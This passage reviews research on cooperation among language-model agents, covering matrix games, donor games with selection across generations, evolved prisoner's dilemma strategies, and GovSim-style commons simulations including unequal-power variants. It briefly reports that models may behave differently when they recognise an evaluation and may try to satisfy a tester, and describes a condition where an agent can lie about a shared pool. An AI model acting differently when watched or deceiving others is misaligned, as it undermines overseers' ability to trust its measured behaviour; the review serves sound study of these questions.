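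No published study appears to have measured how often models suspect a test while playing matrix games, or how this affects their cooperation. The 17 justifications in the similarity study did not include suspicion of a test. An experimenter could keep the game fixed and add a line saying that the prompt is a test of cooperation, a test of arithmetic, or a test of something unspecified. If only the mention of cooperation raised the cooperation rate, the model would probably be trying to satisfy the tester. A bare payoff table looks so unlike ordinary work that a model may suspect a test even without the added line, so the experiment would also need a version disguised as a real task.

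### Tilli's case against more prisoner's dilemmas

Cecilia Tilli brought many of these concerns together in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (November 2025). Tilli argues that toy experiments with current models can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Stronger models have affected the argument's four premises differently.

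One concern is that matrix games are too simple. A choice in a small game is easy to label as cooperative but hard to generalize from, while in a complex scenario it is hard to separate cooperativeness from reasoning skill. Better models won't make matrix games richer, but they may make complex scenarios easier to interpret, because fewer failures will come from poor planning or arithmetic. Stronger models already last longer in GovSim, a simulation of shared resources.

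Tilli also argues that models depend too much on context, including framing unrelated to the game. This still holds for many 2026 models. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate depended heavily on the format of its persona. Han and colleagues recommend that studies routinely report how sensitive models are to payoff scale. But the problem is uneven, since multiplying the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference in the similarity study.

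The premise that has held up least well is that models are not very strategic or goal-oriented. Tilli worried that a model might cooperate through incompetence and give false reassurance, which fits GPT-4o's drop in cooperation from 96% to 33% once it reasoned. By contrast, the newer models in the similarity study nearly always defected when they had no reason to cooperate, and most cooperated when given one. Models are still not consistent maximizers, though. Even with a stated goal, only one of the five models in the shared-risk game came close to responding to risk as a maximizer would.

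The evidence for Tilli's last premise, that models may behave differently because they recognize an evaluation, has become stronger. It comes from safety tests rather than games, so the size of any effect on cooperation rates is unknown.

As an alternative, Tilli proposes measuring 27 separate properties of agents, grouped into five clusters: basic motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitment, norms, and strategy. Examples include altruism, keeping commitments at a cost, willingness to punish on behalf of others, and how easily other agents can exploit the agent. Researchers would study how each property affects the outcomes of interactions and, separately, how strongly a given agent has it. They could measure one property with many different tasks, including some that are hard to recognize as tests.

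This would help to separate the causes of cooperation, but it doesn't solve the problem of portability. Dong and colleagues found that choices in the dictator game, an obvious measure of altruism, varied with the story more than choices in most other games. Tilli acknowledges that a badly chosen or defined property could undermine the work built on it, and that an agent may show a property in one group but not another. Current models' motives also come largely from training to be helpful and harmless, so they may reveal little about future agents with other purposes.

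Tilli therefore keeps simulations as a check on predictions. Researchers would measure the agents' properties, predict how a group of them will behave, and then run the simulation. The two 2025 studies show why this check is useful. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o act as a third party, it punished unfair players in 98 of 100 trials, which might suggest that a group of GPT-4o agents would punish often. But in the game with sanctioning institutions, GPT-4o groups contained no free-riders and used rewards instead of punishments.

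## Donor games and selection across generations

Users drop deployed agents that do badly and copy the instructions of those that do well, so the typical agent may end up behaving quite differently from the one first tested. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) modeled this process on a small scale using the donor game, in which players can help others who will never be able to repay them.

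### How helping strangers can pay

In the donor game, a donor can give up an amount c so that a recipient gains a larger amount b. The game is a social dilemma, but helping can still benefit the donor through indirect reciprocity, where a player who helps one person becomes more likely to get help from someone else. Indirect reciprocity requires donors to know something about a recipient's reputation.

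Suppose everyone follows the rule "help, unless you know that the recipient refused to help". Let q be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a player who follows the rule gains b − c. A player who never helps pays nothing and gets help only from donors who don't know its record, for an average gain of (1 − q)b. Following the rule is better when

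b − c > (1 − q)b,

which simplifies to qb > c. In Vallinder and Hughes's game the benefit is twice the cost, so a donor must know the recipient's reputation more than half the time. If the benefit were 1.5 times the cost, q would have to exceed two thirds, and if it were three times the cost, one third.

The condition protects the group only against players who never help. A player who helps everyone, including known free riders, earns as much as a rule-follower when there are no free riders. Such players can therefore spread by chance, and free riders can then exploit them. To resist this, a group needs a norm under which refusing to help a free rider doesn't damage the refuser's reputation. Donors can apply that norm only if they know whom a recipient refused to help.

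### Twelve agents and ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes started with 12 copies of one model and gave each 10 units of a resource. They told the agents that their goal was to maximize their units after the final round and that the better-performing half would survive. Each agent first wrote a one-sentence strategy. In each of 12 rounds, the software paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other. The recipient got twice that amount. Agents alternated between the two roles, and no pair met twice. The agents did not know how many rounds there would be, so they could not plan to defect in the last one.

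Before choosing, a donor saw what share of its resources the recipient had given on its last turn, and to whom. The donor also saw what that earlier partner had given before that, and the history went back one step further. After the first round, a donor therefore always knew something about the recipient, so q was close to 1. The game easily meets the condition qb > c, but the formula is only a rough guide here because it assumes a yes-or-no choice with a fixed cost.

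At the end of the game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote modified versions of the strategies, and joined the next game. This continued for ten generations. Agents that receive in the last round have an advantage, so the researchers played each generation's game twice, with every agent a last-round recipient once. They ranked the agents by their average result across the two games. They ran the whole process five times for each model.

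They measured cooperation by the average number of units at the end of a game. This average grows much faster than generosity, because donated units can double again in later rounds. The table shows the results the rules would produce if every donor always gave the same share.

| Share given by every donor | Average units after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 60% | 931 |
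| 100% | 30,720 |

Increasing donations from 50% to 60% more than doubles final resources, so two models can differ much more in final resources than in behavior.

### Results for three models from 2024

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with the most resources on average, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Only Claude's average rose across generations. Results also varied between runs of the same model. Claude's resources grew substantially in three runs, but cooperation never developed in the other two. Several Gemini runs improved for a few generations and then fell sharply. GPT-4o declined in all five runs, though only slightly in absolute terms. In each model's best run, the average donation rose 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell 1.65% for GPT-4o.

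The written strategies changed too. One first-generation Claude agent planned to give 40% at first and then the average of the last three donations it could see, with a minimum of 10% and a maximum of 70%. A tenth-generation Claude agent started at 62%, then gave a weighted average of recent donations plus 19 percentage points, up to a cap of 89%. If a whole group followed the later rule, donations would reach the cap by about the third round. An agent that gave nothing would still get roughly a quarter of the next donor's resources, less than a third of what a generous agent would get. The later strategy also included an instruction to raise donations near the end of the game, which had no effect because the agents did not know when it would end.

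In a typical GPT-4o strategy, by contrast, the opening donation fell from 20% in the first generation to 6% in the tenth, and the tenth-generation version also capped donations at 42%. Gemini's strategies rarely mentioned numbers and changed less, though later ones added a "dynamic forgiveness factor".

Vallinder and Hughes also tried a version in which a donor could punish the recipient by spending some of its own units to take away twice as many. Claude's average resources rose substantially and more of its runs succeeded. Gemini's average resources fell sharply because its agents punished in 14.29% of encounters. GPT-4o's changed little, and its agents punished in 1.65% of encounters.

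Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four times across all five runs, so punishment itself can't have done much to discipline free riders. The threat of punishment may have helped, since the prompt reminded agents that others could punish them too. Chance could also explain the result, because Claude's runs varied widely without punishment.

The main pattern held when the researchers multiplied donations by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2, with Claude still improving, Gemini changing little and GPT-4o declining. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, however, Claude improved less and Gemini's modest gains disappeared. Seeing more history may have let agents distinguish free riders from those who had refused to help free riders, or it may simply have shown them how generous the group was.

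### First-generation donations as a forecast

First-generation donations averaged 44% and 47% in the two Claude runs that failed, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded, so any cutoff between 47% and 50% separates the two groups. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group whose initial cooperation is below some threshold will inevitably end up in mutual defection. This fits strategies like the first-generation one above, because agents that copy the average of recent donations tend to keep a group near its starting level.

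But the evidence for a threshold is weak. Even if early generosity had nothing to do with the outcome, there would be a one in ten chance that the two failures were the two least generous runs. The researchers also proposed the threshold after seeing the results. Their supplement has ten more Claude runs with the same settings, which would make a better test.

Early generosity would also have ranked the three models correctly, at least in their best runs. But it would have predicted the size of the gap poorly, since Claude started out only slightly more generous than Gemini.

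These forecasts had the advantage of using the same model, game and prompt. Forecasting from a score in a separate matrix game would be harder. The least generous successful run differed from the most generous failure by only three percentage points, and changing a persona's format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by far more than that. Even a source game that measured the right disposition would probably be too imprecise to predict which side of such a threshold a group would fall on.

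### Selection or rewriting

Cooperation can change across generations because generous agents survive more often, or because newcomers make the strategies they read more or less generous. In six generations of Claude's best run, against two of GPT-4o's, survivors had been increasingly generous compared with the agents that dropped out, which suggests selection. But Claude's newcomers were also often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less so. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design can't rule out a bias in how newcomers change the strategies they read.

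Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, included a control without selection, which the donor game lacked. Their agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each received. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for each token, the small unit of text used to bill for output. When an agent went bankrupt, one with a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced it. In the control, the researchers removed agents at random and replaced them with agents whose prompts were rewritten copies of random survivors' prompts.

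Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined errors and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. Without selection, it rose from 38% to 67%. This increase was not statistically significant across ten runs, but it was about half as large as the one in the market that fined errors, so rewriting alone may have contributed a good deal to the improvement there. If the same is true of the donor game, Claude's success may depend more on how it edits advice, which matrix games don't measure, than on how it treats free riders.

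The market that charged for tokens also shows that selection can change a trait that nobody rewards or punishes. It charged nothing for wrong answers, but agents that wrote less also calculated less accurately, so accuracy fell along with token use. In eight of ten runs of this market, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. When so few founders leave descendants, the quirks of one early prompt can shape the whole outcome. This may also help explain why identical donor games turned out so differently.

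### Donor games with newer models

Vallinder and Hughes's ranking of Claude above Gemini and Gemini above GPT in cooperation rests on one model per family, all from 2024, and no published study appears to have rerun their experiment with newer models. Claude models also cooperated most in Affonso's repeated games, but in those games the same two players could reward and punish each other directly.

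The closest extension does not include selection across generations. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had eight models play a donation game in which the donor chose whether to donate, and told each agent to maximize its own long-term payoff. In one version, only the donor and recipient knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient posted a public message about the donor, which could range from praise to harsh criticism.

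Zhu and colleagues proved that self-interested agents can sustain cooperation in the second version if the game has no end and they value the next round's payoff at least c/b times as much as the current round's. Always defecting is also an equilibrium. Defection is the only equilibrium in the first version, and in any game with a known last round, even if everyone can see every action. Zhu and colleagues therefore criticize Vallinder and Hughes for using a finite game. Vallinder and Hughes's agents did not know when the game would end, which weakens the objection.

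| Model | Cooperation without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Six models never cooperated without gossip, but with gossip their rates ranged from 69% to 100%. In a source game without gossip, all six would have looked equally uncooperative. The lower rates with gossip have wide margins of error because each is an average of only five runs. No Claude model took part, so the experiment can't test whether Claude would still rank first, as it did in 2024. GPT-4o Mini did far better than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whereas in 2024 the Gemini model did better than the GPT model.

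Cooperation also dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0 and didn't explain which was good. An agent can fail to cooperate just because it doesn't understand the reputation system, even if its incentives and disposition haven't changed.

### Prisoner's dilemma strategies under selection

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing moves one at a time. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three kinds of prompt. One described the game plainly, one presented it as a story such as a trade negotiation, and one had the model criticize and revise its first attempt. GPT-4o then turned all the strategies into code.

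A procedure called a Moran process then simulated selection among the attitudes. Each of 12 players had one of the three attitudes and drew a random strategy of that type for every match. After every player had played every other for 1,000 rounds, the software copied one player, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and replaced a random player with the copy. This cycle repeated until all 12 had the same attitude. An attitude with no advantage should take over in a share of runs roughly equal to its share of the starting population.

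GPT-4o's strategies from the plain prompt show how selection can favor a strategy that loses a single match. When an aggressive strategy met a cooperative one, it averaged 2.09 points per round to its opponent's 1.55. But two cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 each when they met, and two aggressive ones averaged 1.81. The table shows average scores in a group of 12 with no neutral players, calculated from those four numbers.

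| Aggressive players | Average for an aggressive player | Average for a cooperative player |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 2.01 | 2.47 |
| 8 of 12 | 1.91 | 1.95 |
| 10 of 12 | 1.86 | 1.68 |

An aggressive player wins every direct encounter but falls behind overall unless the group has more than eight aggressive players. Aggression took over in only 14% of runs that started with equal numbers of the three attitudes. It took over in 66% of runs that started with eight aggressive players, which is close to its starting share. Someone forecasting only from who wins a match would therefore have been wrong about the balanced runs. Knowing only that cooperators do better in a balanced group would also have led to a wrong forecast for a group with ten aggressive players.

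*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, May 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. The table shows how often aggression took over from a starting share of 67% in both studies.

| Model | Plain prompt | Story | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 35% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
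| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |

Aggression never exceeded its starting share, so selection did not favor it in any of these conditions. The models' ranking depended heavily on the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted aggression best with the plain prompt but was among the worst after self-criticism, which made its aggressive strategies almost as profitable as its cooperative ones. GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest rate of aggressive takeover after self-criticism, so GPT-4o's last place in the donor game is weak evidence about OpenAI's later models. Aggression did better when each move had a 10% chance of flipping by accident. Groups of the four newer models that started with an aggressive majority then became fully aggressive in 52% to 77% of runs.

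A higher cooperation rate can even go with a greater risk that a model's aggressive strategies take over. In *Not a Monolith*, which applied the same procedure to Chinese models, Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated. They provoked so much retaliation that they earned less than half as much as its cooperative strategies, and they took over in only 1% of runs from a balanced start. DeepSeek V4 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated with cooperators 28% of the time and took over in 9% of those runs. In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated far more than those of the other three newer models, and took over in 14% of balanced runs, against 2% for the rest. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies treated cooperators much as DeepSeek's did and rarely took over. Still, aggressive strategies that sometimes cooperate may be more dangerous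 to a group than those that never do, because they earn enough for others to copy them.

Counts of how often the cooperative attitude wins are less reliable than these figures, because cooperative and neutral strategies play almost identically and which of them finishes first is often close to random. In *Not a Monolith*, cooperation won most often in 6 of 12 combinations of model and prompt when GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the code, and in 9 of 12 when a different model did.

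### Larger groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies for group games, where players can't single out a defector for punishment. They used a public goods game, a shared-risk game in which half the group must contribute to avert a disaster, and a game with a shared resource that shrinks if players take too much. The prompts asked for either collective or selfish strategies.

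They then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, who tended to copy others with higher payoffs. The first version, from February 2026, found that newer models tended to produce worse results for the group than older ones. A revised version used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. The table shows each model's share of users after about 2,000 generations, in groups of 4 and 64, along with the share who asked for collective behavior. A welfare score of 100% is the best possible result.

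| Game and group size | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Collective users | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 37% | 44% | 18% | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods, 64 | 9% | 18% | 73% | 11% | 4% |
| Shared risk, 4 | 37% | 17% | 47% | 18% | 57% |
| Shared risk, 64 | 6% | 7% | 87% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource, 4 | 8% | 84% | 8% | 56% | 91% |
| Shared resource, 64 | 47% | 19% | 35% | 19% | 15% |

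GPT was the least popular model for public goods in groups of four and by far the most popular in groups of 64, mostly with selfish prompts. This is partly because a contributor gets back half of each contribution in a group of four but only a thirty-second in a group of 64. Collective users are also more likely to meet only each other in small groups. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 random groups of four is entirely collective, compared with almost no groups of 64, and the members of these groups earn enough to attract imitators.

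The researchers also measured how often the strategies cooperated in four-player games, averaged over every possible history of play. In the public goods game, Claude's and GPT's collective strategies cooperated 68% and 67% of the time, and their selfish ones 8% and 9%. Despite these similar rates, GPT had eight times as many users as Claude after selection in large groups. In the shared resource game, Gemini's strategies cooperated least of the three under both kinds of prompt, but Gemini took over most of the population in groups of four, and welfare reached 91%.

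An average over every possible history gives rare situations the same weight as common ones, and it leaves out what each strategy earns in them. The researchers' tests of mixed groups are more useful for forecasting, because they varied the proportion of selfish strategies and recorded the payoff. Gemini's strategies managed the shared resource well in groups of four, whatever the mix. In groups of 64, even a Gemini group made up entirely of collective strategies reached only 50% of the best possible result.

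Poor coordination can also look like selfishness in such tests. In the February version, GPT-5 Mini did very badly in the shared-risk game with 16 or more players, partly because some of its strategies relied on a rota, such as even-numbered players contributing in even rounds. The players had no way to agree on a rota, and when the others did not follow it, these strategies withheld contributions as punishment.

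## Simulated commons where agents overharvest

Willis, Zhao and colleagues had models write their strategies for a shared resource in advance. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, in which agents instead decide each month how much to take, see what the others took and then talk about it. Most of the agents destroyed the resource within a month or two. The researchers then tested whether the agents were unable or unwilling to preserve it.

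### Twelve months at the lake

Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the software removes all the catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the software hands out the fish at random until none are left. The agents then see what everyone caught and discuss it in a group chat. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. The lake collapses for good if the stock falls below 5 tons. Otherwise the run lasts 12 months.

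Each agent is told to maximize its income "in the long run over many months" but not when the game ends, so GovSim cannot test an agent's restraint in a known last round. In a second version, the agents are shepherds whose flocks each eat a hectare of a common pasture, and in a third, they own factories that pollute 1% of a shared river for each pallet of goods. All three versions follow the same equations.

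If the lake holds h tons and the group catches x, next month's stock is the smaller of 100 and 2(h − x). The stock does not shrink as long as 2(h − x) ≥ h, so x can be at most h/2. Piatti and colleagues call this limit the sustainability threshold. The group can take 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 per agent, and the remaining 50 double to 100. If each agent takes 15, only 25 tons remain and the next month starts with 50. The agents then ask for 75 tons again, get all 50, and leave nothing to regrow.

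| Each agent tries to take | Month in which the lake empties | Total catch per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | Never | 120 tons over 12 months |
| 11 tons | 4 | 39 tons |
| 12 tons | 3 | 32 tons |
| 15 tons | 2 | 25 tons |
| 20 tons | 1 | 20 tons |

A single extra ton per agent is enough to empty the lake in four months, unless the agents cut back as the stock falls.

One agent can still gain by cheating. Suppose one takes 20 tons from a full lake while the other four take 10 each. The lake recovers only to 80 tons, and all five must limit themselves to 6 tons each the next month to refill it. Over the two months, the cheater catches 26 tons instead of 20, each of the others catches 16, and the group catches 10 tons less than it would have without the cheating. The cheater gains only because the others hold back, so this is a social dilemma.

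### What a prisoner's dilemma leaves out

In a prisoner's dilemma, the model chooses between two letters, one of which is the cooperative action. A GovSim agent has to estimate regrowth to work out how much it can take and still cooperate, and that amount changes with the stock. Ten tons is a fair share of a full lake but far too much when the lake holds 40 tons, because the group can then sustainably take only 20. Researchers have also run a one-shot common-pool game on 41 models, which has a shared resource but no regrowth to estimate.

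Agents that find the right total catch still have to agree on how to divide it. A total of 50 tons can mean 10 each, or 30 for one agent and 5 for each of the others. *Kant-Q* (2026) trained simple learning programs, which use no language, on a simplified version of the fishery. When the programs shared a reward for the group's total catch, the lake survived all 12 months and they caught an average of 113 tons each, but they divided the catch unequally. They caught 120 tons each when the training method made them all choose the same action.

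Finally, each agent has to keep to the quota for months, even after someone else exceeds it. This is the part that a repeated prisoner's dilemma comes closest to measuring. But the lake also ends up empty if the group misjudges the regrowth or never settles on a quota.

An agent may also overfish because it expects the others to. If four agents ask for everything, the fifth gains nothing by holding back, so emptying the lake immediately is an equilibrium. Expectations matter most in the first month, because the agents choose their first catch before they talk.

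### The 2024 results

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version, at temperature 0. They tested models from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, all now obsolete. The table shows how often the resource lasted all 12 months for the five models with at least one such run.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
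| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

GPT-4o's groups lasted 9.3 months on average. Most of the weaker models emptied the resource in the first month, which left each agent with 20 tons.

The results depended heavily on the scenario, which the overall figures don't show. GPT-4-turbo never failed in the fishery and never succeeded in the pasture, while Claude 3 Opus did best in the pasture and failed every pollution run. Ranking the models by their fishery results would have picked the wrong model for the pasture, although the equations are identical. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only fish, whereas a shepherd has to convert numbers of sheep into amounts of grass. That may explain the lower averages outside the fishery, but not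 why Claude did better in the pasture than in the fishery.

A group can also survive by fishing too cautiously. GPT-4o's agents preserved the lake in every run but caught only 71 tons each of a possible 120. On survival alone, they would score as well as a group whose agents each caught all 120.

Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of discussion by removing it for the four models with an overall survival rate above 10%. The share of catches that GovSim counts as excessive rose from about 24% to 45%. Average survival fell by one month, which was not statistically significant, and the effect varied by scenario. GPT-4o's fishing groups still lasted all 12 months without discussion, but its factory groups collapsed after 2.4 months, compared with 9.2 months with discussion. Qwen-110B's fishing groups lasted longer without discussion.

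In another test, a newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The newcomer was prompted to want only to make money and not to care whether any fish remained. GPT-4o's overall survival rate dropped from 53.3% to 33.3%. All five fishing groups survived, but every pasture and pollution group collapsed. In one fishing group, the newcomer took a large catch at first but cut back after the others objected. The experiment also changed the other agents' prompts to make them care about their village, so it may understate the damage a selfish newcomer would do to an ordinary group. *Social Priors* (2026) later replaced one of five fishers with a model trained to be prosocial or antisocial, and found that this changed how the whole group fared.

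### Short questions as predictors of survival

Piatti and colleagues also gave each model four kinds of short question about the resource, with 150 problems of each kind. They then checked how well the scores predicted the number of months that the model's groups survived, using R², the share of the variation in survival between models that a straight line through the test scores accounts for.

| Question | R² with survival time |
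|---|---|
| If each agent takes a given amount, how much will there be next month? | 0.69 |
| How much would you take this month? | 0.92 |
| What is the most each agent can take without shrinking the stock, if all take the same? | 0.76 |
| The same question, without the statement that all take the same | 0.82 |

Three of these questions have a correct numerical answer and test only skill. Their high correlations suggest that many of the 2024 groups collapsed because the models could not work out how much was safe to take. The fourth question asks for the model's own choice, and any catch at or below the sustainable limit counts as correct. To pass, a model must be able to find the limit and willing to respect it, which may be why this question predicts survival best. The question also repeats the wording of the simulation's harvest prompt and is closer to a single month of the target setting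 than to a matrix game.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the models scored poorly and their groups lasted about a month, so a few strong models largely determine the fitted line. Among the strong models, scores predicted survival less reliably. Averaged over the three stories, Qwen-110B made a sustainable choice 25% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 19%, but Claude's groups lasted 6.9 months and Qwen's 4.5. Stronger models also tend to do better at most things, so a general test of mathematics might have predicted survival too. Piatti and colleagues did not test the line on models other than those they used to fit it.

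A model that can calculate the sustainable limit may still exceed it. In the pasture scenario, Llama-3-70B correctly found the limit in 97% of problems that said all shepherds would take the same number of flocks. But when the researchers asked how many flocks it would take, it never gave a sustainable answer, and its groups destroyed the pasture in the first month of every run. The model either did not calculate the limit when choosing or ignored the result.

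### Asking what happens if everyone does the same

Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of telling agents the limit. They added a line to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, which was 10 tons when the lake was full. The line was based on what philosophers and psychologists call "universalization", the practice of judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Excluding two cases that were already at the maximum, the line lengthened survival by four months on average and raised each agent's total catch by 29 units.

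In the fishery, Claude 3 Haiku evidently overfished because it didn't know the sustainable limit. On its own it found the limit in at most 9% of problems, and its groups emptied the lake in the first month. When the extra line gave it the limit, all five groups lasted the full year and caught 109 tons per agent. An agent that wanted to grab as much as possible would have had no reason to change its behavior after learning the limit.

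Llama-3-70B's results are harder to explain. The line also extended the survival of its fishing and factory groups from one month to 12, but its shepherds still destroyed the pasture in the first month. Not knowing the limit can't be the cause, because the shepherds were able to work it out and the prompt also stated it. A general unwillingness to cooperate can't explain theDestruction either, because the same model held back in the other two stories. Its restraint seems to have depended on the wording of the task, much like the choices Dong and colleagues studied in simpler games.

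The line combines a moral principle with a useful number, and later work suggests that most of its effect came from the number. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) compared several kinds of moral and social reasoning and found that prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025), older models benefited greatly from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better when they had to infer it.

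### Reproductions and newer models

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. Every model tested in both studies passed or failed as it had in the original. Among the new models, DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fish stock for 12 months in every run and caught 119 tons per agent. GPT-4o-mini depleted the stock in the first month, but with the universalization line it caught the maximum of 120 tons per agent.

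DeepSeek-V3's success in the fishery is surprising given that it defected almost every time in Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-4o nearly always cooperated. Both models preserved the lake, but GPT-4o's agents caught far less. DeepSeek-V3's two results are compatible if it follows its incentives, because defecting earns more in a one-shot dilemma, while emptying the lake deprives an agent of nearly all its future income. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different prompts.

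Reasoning models fit the same explanation. They cooperated less than ordinary models in Li and Shirado's games, but van Erven and colleagues found that reasoning models did better in GovSim than general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio et al. found that a small reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, could sustain the resource. This contradicts the 2024 conclusion that only the largest models can.

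Curvo and colleagues also mixed models in one group and showed that models with similar self-play scores can do very differently with other partners. GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 did almost equally well when they fished only with copies of themselves. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake survived every run, but when it joined four GPT-4-turbo agents, the lake lasted 3.7 months on average and never survived the year. In both groups, GPT-4o-mini overfished at first and then agreed to take less. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, one run in three succeeded. With three GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake collapsed in the first month, before the agents could talk.

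Survival also depended on the story in the prompt. In a new version built on the same mathematics, five housemates had to remove trash before it made their house unlivable. Curvo and colleagues ran 11 models in both versions. Three always lasted a year in the fishery, while eight did so in the house. The agents in the house also proposed taking turns, which they did not do in the fishery. The models may have learned from their training text that people share out chores. If so, their success in the house is weak evidence of how they would treat something they wanted to keep for themselves. Translating the fishery prompt into Japanese made little difference to survival.

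In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) changed only what the agents' prompts said about their relationships. They told each agent how favorably the others regarded one another, how much they trusted one another, or how far they followed one another's proposals. Groups of three generally preserved the lake better when told that all these relationships were positive than when told that all were negative, and the difference was clearly above zero in 10 of 12 combinations of model and relationship. Compared with saying nothing about relationships, though, describing them as positive helped some models and hurt others. GPT-4.1 hardly changed in groups of five, Llama-3.3-70B often improved, and GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B sometimes got worse. Even telling the agents that they felt neutral toward each other changed the results.

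The best survival rate of 53.3% therefore describes the models of early 2024. No published study appears to have run the standard simulation on the strongest models released since mid-2026. The closest recent evidence comes from modified versions of the simulation. Current models handle the arithmetic well in these versions, but many groups still fail when power is unequal or resources are scarce.

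### Unequal power

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts a laboratory experiment with human players into a simulation of four agents. The pool starts at $120 and doubles after each round up to that limit, so the agents can take a total of $60, or $15 each, without shrinking the pool from round to round. There is no discussion phase. In the equal version, all four agents choose at the same time and can each take up to $30. In the "boss" version, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last but can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

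The table shows how often the pool lasted 12 rounds for six of the 11 models, with five runs per entry. All four agents in a group ran on the same model.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
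| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five of the six models scored 100% under equal power, so that score could not have predicted which of them would fail under a king. GPT-5's score fell from 100% under equal power to 0% under a king, while the older GPT-4o sustained the pool in every run.

Perfect scores are also easier to reach in Borah's game than in GovSim. Each of Borah's agents earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves in the pool. An agent that takes $3 more gains $1 but loses $0.75 from its share of the remainder, so restraint costs it only $0.25 in that round. In GovSim, fish left in the lake earn nothing until someone catches them. This may be why GPT-4o-mini succeeded in Borah's equal version without any discussion but failed immediately in Curvo and colleagues' fishery.

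Borah's prompts also state how many rounds remain, and in at least one case agents with a perfect score seem to have grabbed more at the end. Llama-3.3-70B's four agents earned a total of 920 in every equal-power run. If each took $15 in every round, they would earn 80 per round and 960 overall. They would earn exactly 920 if they did this for 11 rounds and then each took the maximum of $30 in the last, when an empty pool no longer mattered.

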